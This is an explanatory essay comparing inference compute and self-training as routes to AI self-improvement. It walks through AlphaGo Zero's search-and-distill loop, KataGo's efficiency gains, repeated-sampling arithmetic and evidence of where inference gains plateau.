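# Would AI systems improve themselves mainly by training on model outputs or by using more inference compute?

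## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make the next ones, with or without human involvement. Developers have two broad ways of getting better work out of current AI systems, and either could contribute to this process. They can let a system compute for longer on each task, or train it on good outputs that it or an earlier version has produced. Researchers disagree about which will matter more. The answer affects how fast AI systems could improve and who would have to pay for the improvement.

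### Recursive self-improvement

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), is the classic statement of the idea. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and such machines to design all the later ones, but he declined to predict what methods they would use, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

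Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later described a mechanism he named "seed AI". According to the *Seed AI* entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, a seed AI may start with very little intelligence. It repeatedly rewrites its own source code, without human help, until its reasoning matches or passes ours. Today's language models fit this description badly because most of what a model can do is stored in its weights, the huge collection of numbers that training sets. The source code is fairly short, and rewriting it does little until somebody trains a model with the new version.

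In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord credits Yudkowsky with the phrase "recursive self-improvement" but uses it far more broadly. His usage covers cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI systems do all of it. It includes a system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. The gains may explode, only speed up progress by some multiple, or soon fizzle out. Under a definition this loose, calling something recursive self-improvement tells us almost nothing about how dramatic it is. But the narrow definition would exclude nearly everything AI companies now do, including the two routes in question.

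### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model's weights determine which token is likely to come next, and developers set those weights in stages.

The first stage of training is pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a large text collection. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Post-training is any later training before release. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour those that score well. A verifier checks whether an output is right or wrong. It may be the rules of a game, a test suite for a computer program, a proof checker, or another model. Mathematics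 and programming have good verifiers, but essay writing has poor ones.

A model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so the simplest way to let it compute for longer is to let it write a longer chain of thought. OpenAI's first model built around this approach was o1, announced in September 2024. Developers call such systems reasoning models.

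Training compute is the computation a developer uses, once per model, to set the model's weights. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, whether for customers or inside a training programme to produce attempts for RL. Published figures for "RL compute" normally combine the inference that produces the attempts with the training that updates the weights. Compute grows so fast that people measure it in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

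The remaining terms describe things one can do with an existing model. Amplification means getting better outputs from a fixed model by using more inference compute, through longer reasoning, search, or sampling many answers and picking one. Distillation means training a model to directly produce the outputs of a model or procedure that uses more compute. Self-training means training a model on outputs that it or an earlier version of it generated. Self-play is self-training in which the model also supplies its own opponent or problems.

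### Paying at each use and paying once

A translator produces a decent page in an hour. Her employer could give her three hours a page to redraft, check and compare alternatives. The pages would improve, but each would cost three times as much, and the quality would drop again if he returned to the old schedule. Or he could have her study her best pages and practise until she writes that well at the first attempt. He would pay for a month of practice once, and every page after that would be better at the old price. The two methods can also be combined, since her best pages are quite likely the ones she had three hours to write.

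Unlike a language model, a human translator learns something from the three hours even if nobody trains her. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so they will be no better for the next task unless the developer trains the model on what it wrote.

More hours on a job can also just mean a bigger job. A book takes longer to translate than a page, even with the same method. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates the two cases by comparing the cost of the computation with what a person would charge for the same task. If an AI system takes on tasks twice as long at twice the cost, the ratio stays the same, and the system has learned to do larger tasks. Redwood Research reserves "inference scaling" for improvements that come from raising the ratio. This is the sense that matters for the translator's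 three hours, and such gains have a natural ceiling because at some point hiring a person becomes cheaper.

A little arithmetic makes the difference between the two kinds of payment precise. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord writes the total compute that a model consumes over its lifetime approximately as

C ≈ N × D + P + d × N × I

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in pre-training, P the compute for post-training, d the number of times people use the model, and I the number of tokens it generates at each use. The formula leaves out constant factors. For a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Ord suggests a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per use. On those numbers, running the model takes as much compute as pre-training it once people have used it ten billion times. He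 believes commercial frontier systems usually pass that point.

Suppose a model has used one unit of compute for pre-training and one for inference, ignoring post-training. Making its answers ten times as long would raise the total to eleven units, and so would pre-training a model of the same size on ten times as much data. But if use then grew tenfold, the total would be 101 units with the longer answers and 20 with the extra training. Someone with a single question, however, could let the model generate trillions of tokens before inference took nearly as much compute as pre-training. These totals don't measure which change would improve the answers more, but they show why heavy everyday use favours gains stored in the weights, while a rare and very valuable problem may justify an enormous amount of inference.

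### Inference at deployment and inference during training

So far, inference compute has seemed to be what is used each time someone runs a model. Ord's 2025 essay complicates this. A few months before he wrote it, unnamed employees at leading AI companies had told reporters that pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's were bringing only modest gains. Meanwhile, OpenAI had published charts showing that o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics test rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute on each problem. Many people concluded that inference would be scaled up next. Ord asked where the extra inference would happen, because the consequences would differ.

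Extra inference compute could be used at deployment, when customers use the model. This can improve the answers without changing the model itself. A user can apply a thousand times the normal amount of compute to a deep mathematical problem and nothing extra to an easy one, whereas pre-training can't be adjusted for each task. Richer users can buy better answers. If every task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same stock of chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

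It could instead happen during training, inside the company. The developer lets a model reason at length or make many attempts, keeps the best results, and trains on them. In the modest version, these results add to the supply of good text for pre-training the next model, which Ord thinks would mostly let the older kind of scaling resume. In the ambitious version, the developer runs a loop of amplifying a model, distilling the amplified outputs into a new model, and then amplifying that one. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any human Go player this way. In his Forethought essay, Ord describes the same loop for language models as arguably a form of recursive self-improvement that could raise general ability, not just skill at a game. He also says nobody knows whether it would work. It might level off quickly, need ever larger models, or take years of engineering.

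### Two readings of "mainly"

When inference can be part of training, the question of whether AI systems will improve themselves mainly by self-training or by inference has two possible meanings, which can have opposite answers.

The question has two readings. The first is about how the computation that goes into an improvement is divided between running models and updating weights. The second is about whether the improvement is stored in the model, so that it does better work than before with the same amount of computation per task. Comparing the old and new models at equal inference compute tests this directly.

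The answer can depend on whether an improvement is classified by where the compute went or by where the gain is stored. Suppose a model makes a thousand equally long attempts at a hard problem, the verifier passes one, and the developer trains the model on that one. Training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much compute as generating it, so the developer uses a thousand units of compute on inference and three on training. This improvement is more than 99 per cent inference if we count compute, but it is all self-training if we look at where the gain is stored, because whatever the model gained is now in its weights and takes no extra compute to use. Real ratios vary enormously with the difficulty of the problems, but inference will use most of the compute wherever successes are rare.

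Some gains are hard to classify because they depend on both training and inference compute. RL can teach a model to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. The skill is in the weights, so the developer pays for it once, but the customer benefits only by paying for the long chain of thought every time. The equal-budget test separates the part of the gain that remains when the model has to keep its reasoning as short as before from the part that disappears. People dispute how large each part has been in practice, and much of the argument about the future depends on the answer.

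Neither reading covers everything in Ord's wide definition. His list of possible feedback loops includes AI systems that design better chips, make pre-training more efficient, or rewrite the software that surrounds a model and gives it tasks. These gains may come from AI systems doing research rather than from training on model outputs. Every loop has a generation time, Ord's term for how long one full round takes. A loop with smaller gains per round can overtake one with larger gains if its rounds are short enough.

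### The main positions

The best-known views in this debate partly answer different questions. Ord's view is about cost. He expects the gains that companies get from more compute to come increasingly from inference, which has to be paid for with every use. He qualifies this view in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a public exchange with readers. He thinks companies will continue to divide compute among pre-training, RL and inference, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2, and he expects the returns from inference to diminish too unless someone finds a new way to turn compute into ability.

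Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for the next model, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. If Branwen is right, heavy spending on inference is an investment in the next model, and Ord could still be right about what customers pay in the meantime.

The third position is that the burden of inference costs fades, because the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues for this position in reply to Ord. It was published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The paper accepts much of Ord's account, including the claim that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs, but doubts that the resulting costs will last.

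## How AlphaGo Zero improved by playing itself

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combined self-training and inference in a program that plays Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever occupies or surrounds more of the board wins. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Both versions first learned to predict human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and three days later it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

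AlphaGo Zero searched ahead during training as well as during matches, and its network learned from the results of that search. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui searched ahead only during matches.

### One round of the loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes in a position and the few moves before it. The network produces a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and a pass) and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. The program could run the network once and play the most probable move, without looking ahead.

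Instead, the program amplifies the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For every move a in the tree, the search records the probability P(a) that the network gave it, the number of visits N(a) so far, and the average value Q(a) of the positions it has reached through that move. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest score:

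Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N(a))

The first term favours moves that have led to good positions. The second favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. The constant c sets the balance between them. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search averages that value into Q for every move along the path.

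Suppose c is 1 and the search has gone through a position 100 times. The network gives move A a probability of 0.6, and A has 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.05, so it scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B keeps leading to good positions, its average will rise and it may finish with most of the visits, so the search can correct the low probability the network gave it.

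AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, taking about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picked moves in proportion to how often the simulations had visited them, to keep the games varied. After that, it always played the most visited move. It also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search so that any move might be tried.

In each round, the best version so far played 25,000 games against itself this way. For every position the program saved the search's probabilities π, which come from the visit counts, and the eventual result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

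l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here p(a) is the network's own probability for move a. The first term penalises the network for errors in predicting the winner. The second, summed over all moves, penalises it for giving low probabilities to moves that received high probabilities from the search. The third is a standard penalty on large weights, scaled by λ.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best, both using search. If it won more than 55 per cent, it replaced the current best in generating self-play games. Search amplified the network by finding better moves than the network would choose alone, and training distilled those moves back into the network. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better moves to train on.

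### What the loop achieved

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero through self-play twice. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, and AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours. The second run used a network with twice as many layers and lasted about 40 days, producing 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move and rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about three games in four.

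| Program | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | one network run per move | 3,055 |

Self-training was only part of the reason AlphaGo went from 176 GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI systems run, to four TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the improving efficiency to better hardware as well as better algorithms. Their chart shows that the chips' rated power had already fallen from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee before AlphaGo Zero existed.

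The self-play loop didn't produce all of AlphaGo Zero's extra strength. The DeepMind researchers trained several network designs on one fixed set of self-play games. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move probabilities and the value in one network added around 600 more. These gains can't simply be subtracted from AlphaGo Zero's 1,446-point lead over AlphaGo Lee, because the design test used smaller networks and shorter training, but a good part of that lead probably came from ordinary engineering.

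A comparison with human data isolates the effect of the loop better. The researchers trained another network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted 54.3 per cent of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The search gave AlphaGo Zero better moves to copy than people's.

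### Cheap play and expensive training

AlphaGo Zero's network, run once per move without search, was rated less than 90 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs. The same kind of network played at random before training, so by the equal-budget test, the self-play loop stored a very large gain in the weights.

But the full program was still 2,130 Elo points stronger than the network alone. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. So the finished system relied on both routes. Training had made each simulation far more useful, but the program still needed many of them at every move to reach its full strength.

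Most of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero went to inference. If games averaged 200 moves, DeepMind ran the network about 9 trillion times to choose moves over the 40 days of training. It updated the weights on about 6 billion positions. Even if updating on a position took three times as much compute as running the network once, inference used nearly 500 times as much compute as the updates. At 0.4 seconds a move, playing the games one after another would have taken more than 70 years, so DeepMind played many of them in parallel.

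AlphaZero, a more general successor that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, also used far more hardware for training than for play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network, but only four TPUs to play. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. Generating the games alone took 20,000 chip-hours over that period, equivalent to more than two years on a single TPU.

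AlphaZero also needed much less search than its rivals. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, yet lost none of their 100 games. It also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. In this case, at least, more inference compute still helped after the network was trained.

### The same idea in Hex and in AI alignment

An experiment with a smaller game suggests that searching for longer would have been a very inefficient substitute for DeepMind's training. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same loop and named it expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. The slow tree search is the "expert", and the fast network that learns to imitate it is the "apprentice".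 Each new apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert better.

In one experiment, the baseline was a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network. Doubling the number of simulations produced a player that beat the baseline in 56 per cent of games. Guiding the search with a network trained on the search's own earlier moves, which is one round of distillation, raised that to 97 per cent. Running the network made the search about half as fast, so each change roughly doubled the time per move. Distillation therefore improved play far more than doubling the inference compute did, although this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the network.

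After further rounds, the program won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion, with both sides using 10,000 simulations. It still won 59.3 per cent when MoHex had ten times as many. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training that did use search, which showed that the gains from search had moved into the network's weights.

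The core of the method worked despite quite large differences in scale and design. Anthony and colleagues used a 9-by-9 board, and they estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much training computation as they did. Their program finished some simulations by playing the game out at random, which AlphaGo Zero never did, and it accepted each new network without a test match. AlphaZero also dropped the test match and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

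Paul Christiano, who researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, arrived at a similar scheme for a different reason. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, posted in October 2017, the day after DeepMind's announcement, he argued that reinforcement learning is dangerous because nobody knows how to get a reward that accurately reflects what we care about. A loop like AlphaGo Zero's repeatedly trains a system to copy the output of a procedure that improves on it. If somebody found a procedure that made a system smarter without changing its aims, the loop could in principle produce a very capable system that was still aligned.

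Christiano's procedure doesn't have to be tree search, and he thought tree search aimed at a real-world goal would fail the test. His example was a question-answering model that splits a question into parts, answers each separately, and learns to give the combined answer directly. This looks much more like a language model reasoning at length than like a Go program.

Christiano's general scheme also has a weakness that AlphaGo Zero doesn't, because a model that splits questions and learns from its own combined answers has no final score to correct it. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which stops the network's predictions from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this sense, and more likely to be stable, than his scheme.

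In *fig's shortform*, the LessWrong user fig points out that Christiano's post wrongly describes AlphaGo Zero's search as playing games out to see who wins. AlphaGo Fan did this, but AlphaGo Zero's search stops at a new position and uses the network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero therefore gets most of its correction from real results during training, when the finished games show which estimates were wrong.

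### How much of the search the network keeps

The Hex apprentice matched the plain search it had learned to imitate, winning 87 of 162 games against it. But that search had no network to guide it and was fairly weak. AlphaGo Zero's network copied a much stronger player and ended more than 2,000 Elo points behind it.

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind took distillation further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), training a network to choose chess moves without any search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that the training data came from Stockfish, so the network learned from the evaluations of a program that searches very deeply. The network was distilled from this outside teacher once, and the process was not repeated in a loop.

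The network had 270 million weights, tiny by the standards of language models, and played at grandmaster level. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its blitz rating on the chess website Lichess as 2,895. The paper also gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Those two ratings come from a computer chess list that uses a different scale, so the gap between them and 2,895 doesn't measure how much strength the distillation lost.

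Leela is a closer parallel to AlphaGo Zero because its networks learn from their own searches. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of these networks, BT4, and cites the Leela team's claim that BT4 reaches grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. In the paper's own match, BT4 beat a human player rated above 2,100 by five games to none, but many players well below grandmaster level could do the same.

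In both games, a single run of a well-trained network seems to reach roughly the level of a strong human professional. Ord's Forethought essay describes AlphaGo Zero's network the same way. This is remarkable because the network doesn't look ahead, while professionals normally think hard about their moves. But the networks have reached their highest ratings with search, and nobody has yet distilled all of that strength into a single run.

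### How much cheaper the loop became

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu, then at the trading firm Jane Street, estimated that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took about 74 GPU-years. Wu's own program, KataGo, overtook ELF's final version after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about 50 times less compute than ELF used. The comparison with AlphaZero is less exact because the chips differ.

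KataGo still began with random play and learned from its own searches. Much of the reduction in compute came from better choices about what to search and what to learn. AlphaZero's training loop has to split compute between playing more games and searching each move more deeply. The network needs many finished games to learn who is winning, because each game yields only one result. It also needs deep searches to learn better moves, because a shallow search mostly returns the moves the network already rated highly.

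Wu dealt with this by varying the depth of search within each game. KataGo searched fully on a random quarter of its turns, using 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later. On the other turns it searched quickly, using 100 simulations at first and 200 later, and it recorded only the fully searched turns for training. The later settings averaged 400 simulations per move, so the same compute produced more finished games than searching fully on every turn.

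Wu also gave KataGo's network more to learn from each game. Besides predicting the winner, it predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the network can use the ownership of the points to locate the mistake, which it couldn't do from the result alone. Wu found that the extra predictions kept helping even after the program had reached roughly the strength of human professionals.

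Any loop that learns from its own searches could vary how deeply it searches, but ownership of points is specific to Go. Even so, a 50-fold saving in compute in about two years, from a project with fewer than 30 GPUs, shows how wasteful the first successful version of a loop can be. Developers then used much of the saving to make the program stronger. KataGo's later networks took over 15,000 GPU-days to train, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which is nearly 30 times as much as Wu's original run.

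### Why Go suited the loop

The network can learn from the search only if the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. In Go it nearly always does, because the program has the exact rules. It can calculate the position that any sequence of moves would produce, without error and in almost no computing time, and then use the network to evaluate that position. Even a weak network may correctly evaluate a position as lost once the search reaches it, despite having failed to predict the loss five moves earlier.

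Every game also ends with a definite result. Human scoring conventions become ambiguous if players stop too early, so DeepMind used stricter scoring rules for training. With those rules, no person had to judge the games. The result may be a crude measure of any single move, because a good move can occur in a lost game, but the errors average out over millions of games. If the network overrates a bad position, the side in that position will eventually lose, and training on that loss lowers the estimate.

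Self-play gives a program an opponent of its own strength. A beginner that only played Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn little about which of its moves were better. A program that plays itself wins about half its games at every stage, so the results remain informative. Silver and colleagues saw steady progress, although earlier researchers had worried that each version would learn to beat the last while forgetting how to beat older ones. Based on their own experiments, Anthony and colleagues suggest that tree search helps avoid this problem because it considers many possible replies and so doesn't fit its plans too closely to the current opponent.

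The loop could work without an opponent. A program could search for solutions to a puzzle, check them, and train on the ones that worked, but it would need another source of puzzles that were neither too easy nor too hard to solve. Exact simulation and reliable results are much harder to replace, and few tasks that people give language models have both.

### Where it levelled off and what it missed

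Ord's Forethought essay describes the end of the 40-day run as a plateau, at which the network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of what the search would choose. The 2,130-point gap shows that the search was still finding better moves, but the network had stopped learning from them.

According to the Hex paper, the gain from each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice can approach that expert. The loop stops when the expert loses its lead or the apprentice can no longer learn from it. A larger network may start it again. KataGo moved to larger networks during training, and its later networks became stronger still, so a plateau may be a limit of one network and training recipe rather than of self-play. But each restart needs more compute or a new idea from the developers.

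High ratings also hid some serious weaknesses. Silver and colleagues had to include AlphaGo's matches against human players when they calculated the ratings, because ratings based only on games between versions of the same program would have been unrealistically high. The program also took much longer in its training to understand ladders, which are long capturing sequences, even though they are among the first things a human beginner learns.

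*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* tested KataGo against adversarial policies. An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it plays well against anyone else. The researchers chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public, and their adversaries beat it. Wu's changes to the training had already protected KataGo from some weaknesses known from earlier Go networks, but not from the ones these adversaries exploited.

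Self-play makes such gaps likely. A program that plays only versions of itself gets little practice in positions that neither side would choose to enter. If the network misjudges one of these positions, the search may avoid it for the wrong reason or never consider it, and the program won't lose the games that would correct the mistake. Go's rules provide a perfect verifier of who won, but it could be applied only to the games KataGo played.

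## What more inference compute buys and where the returns stop

AlphaGo Zero could search ahead because it had the exact rules of Go, but a language model has nothing as reliable when it writes a proof or repairs a program. More inference compute can still improve its answers, but how much depends on how well developers or the model can find the mistakes.

### Ways to use more compute on one task

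A model predicts each token from the text before it, including the tokens it has already generated. In a longer chain of thought, it can therefore build on intermediate results, detect an error or try a second approach. The model has to generate these tokens in order, so ten times as many take roughly ten times as long.

A developer can instead run the model many times on the same problem. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the answers differ. The attempts can all run at once on separate chips, but none can use another's results. A program then has to choose among the answers. It can return the most common one, or check them all with a verifier and return one that passes.

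Tree search scores partial answers as well as finished ones. The program gets several possible next steps from the model, scores the result of each, and continues from the best. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. With a perfect check after every step, the program would need only about 20 tries at single steps. But a proof checker can only confirm that a step is valid, not that it helps complete the proof. The search needs an estimate of whether the step helps, often from another model, and a bad estimate will make it abandon good lines of reasoning.

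An agent is a model that does a task by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web, and reading the results. In a team of agents, each can reason at length about its own part of the task and send messages to the others. This combines the benefits of long reasoning and parallel work, but coordination uses some of the compute.

### The chance that one attempt in many is right

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a particular problem on each attempt. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

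1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 independent attempts, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 0.13. The table applies the same formula to easier and harder problems.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
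|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

If p is ten times smaller, the model needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model scores 2 per cent on a benchmark because it always solves the same two problems out of 100, running it 100 times on every problem still gives a score of 2 per cent. The big gains come from problems the model solves occasionally.

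### Picking out the right answer

A user who can't tell which answers are correct gains little from an 87 per cent chance that 100 attempts include a correct answer. If she picks one at random, her chance of being right is 2 per cent, the same as with a single attempt.

Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If the model gets the right number 30 per cent of the time and no wrong number comes up more than 10 per cent of the time, a vote among 100 attempts will almost always be right. But if the right answer comes up 2 per cent of the time and one wrong answer comes up 30 per cent of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which is difficult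 with proofs because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common.

A perfect verifier would deliver the full 87 per cent, but an imperfect one can lose most of it. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, then from 100 attempts it will accept, on average, two right answers and about five wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 29 per cent chance of being right. Making ten thousand attempts would produce more accepted answers but wouldn't change that chance. To raise it to 90 per cent, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one wrong answer in 440. Harder problems need an even stricter verifier, because a larger share of the answers are wrong.

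### What a straight line on the chart means

OpenAI's charts for o1 showed its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rising in a fairly straight line as it used more inference compute. Ord explained in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this was less impressive than it looked because the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied compute by the same factor.

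A straight line on such a chart has the form

A = a + b × log₁₀(C)

In the formula A = a + b log₁₀ C, A is accuracy, C is compute, and a and b are constants. Increasing compute from C₁ to C₂ raises accuracy by b × log₁₀(C₂/C₁), so the gain depends only on the ratio between the two amounts. If b is 15 percentage points, every further 15 points requires ten times as much compute. Going from 20 to 80 per cent then takes 10,000 times the original compute, and the last 15 points account for 90 per cent of the total.

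Exponential growth in compute is typical of brute force, so Ord compared o1 with a brute-force experiment. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and took the best solution. Their results also formed fairly straight lines between about 20 and 80 per cent, so the shape of o1's line couldn't show that o1 did any better than brute force. Ord guessed that it did, but OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis, so nobody outside the company could tell by how much.

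A more recent experiment suggests one reason repeated attempts produce such lines. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. For a model of a given size, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the problems got larger.

If a model's chance p of solving a problem in one attempt falls exponentially with the problem's size n, then p = e^(−n/s), where s depends on the model. A problem of size n then takes around e^(n/s) attempts, so k attempts will solve problems up to a size of about s × ln k. Multiplying the attempts by ten adds only about 2.3 × s to that size. If a benchmark has equal numbers of problems of every size, the model's score will rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts until every problem is solved.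 The derivation assumes a perfect verifier and independent attempts, so real returns could easily be worse.

A few months after o1, OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, compared with 32 per cent for o1. The version of o3 that scored 88 per cent used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark. Ord considered the chart of scores against compute weak evidence of how much better o3 was, because it never showed the two models using the same amount of compute. He did think o3 had probably improved, because each model's points seemed to follow a separate line.

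The cost of reaching a given score has fallen steeply since then, but this moves the whole line to the left without making it steeper. Ord would have been more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. His example of a steeper line is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game program skip moves that can't affect its choice. If every position offers 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000 positions. At best, pruning halves the exponent, so the program can look eight moves ahead by examining about the same number of positions.

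### Where the measured gains have stopped

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looked for plateaus in public test results. Ruiloba Portilla did this work as a fellow with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed international limits on training compute. If inference could raise ability indefinitely, a developer could stay under those limits and still build a dangerous system.

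He used four benchmarks: AIME, graduate-level science questions, a broad exam of expert questions, and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He did the same for each half-year of model releases that had enough data. In every period, the gains shrank as tokens increased, and scores eventually levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores generally peaked at higher token counts. But the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

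These curves mostly compare different models, not one model with different budgets. A model may write a lot because it is inefficient or stuck, so lower scores at the highest token counts don't prove that the extra tokens lowered them. Some of the flattening may also come from the benchmarks, since no model can score above 100 per cent on AIME. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling with a filter. The plateaus he found are therefore good evidence that a single run can't improve indefinitely, but weaker evidence about what a thousand runs and a good verifier could do.

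Testing one model at several reasoning settings is a cleaner comparison. Ruiloba Portilla did this with two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model, which had used nine times as much training compute, scored higher at every token budget, but the gain from extra reasoning varied a lot between tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks. Each rate of gain was calculated from only two settings, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

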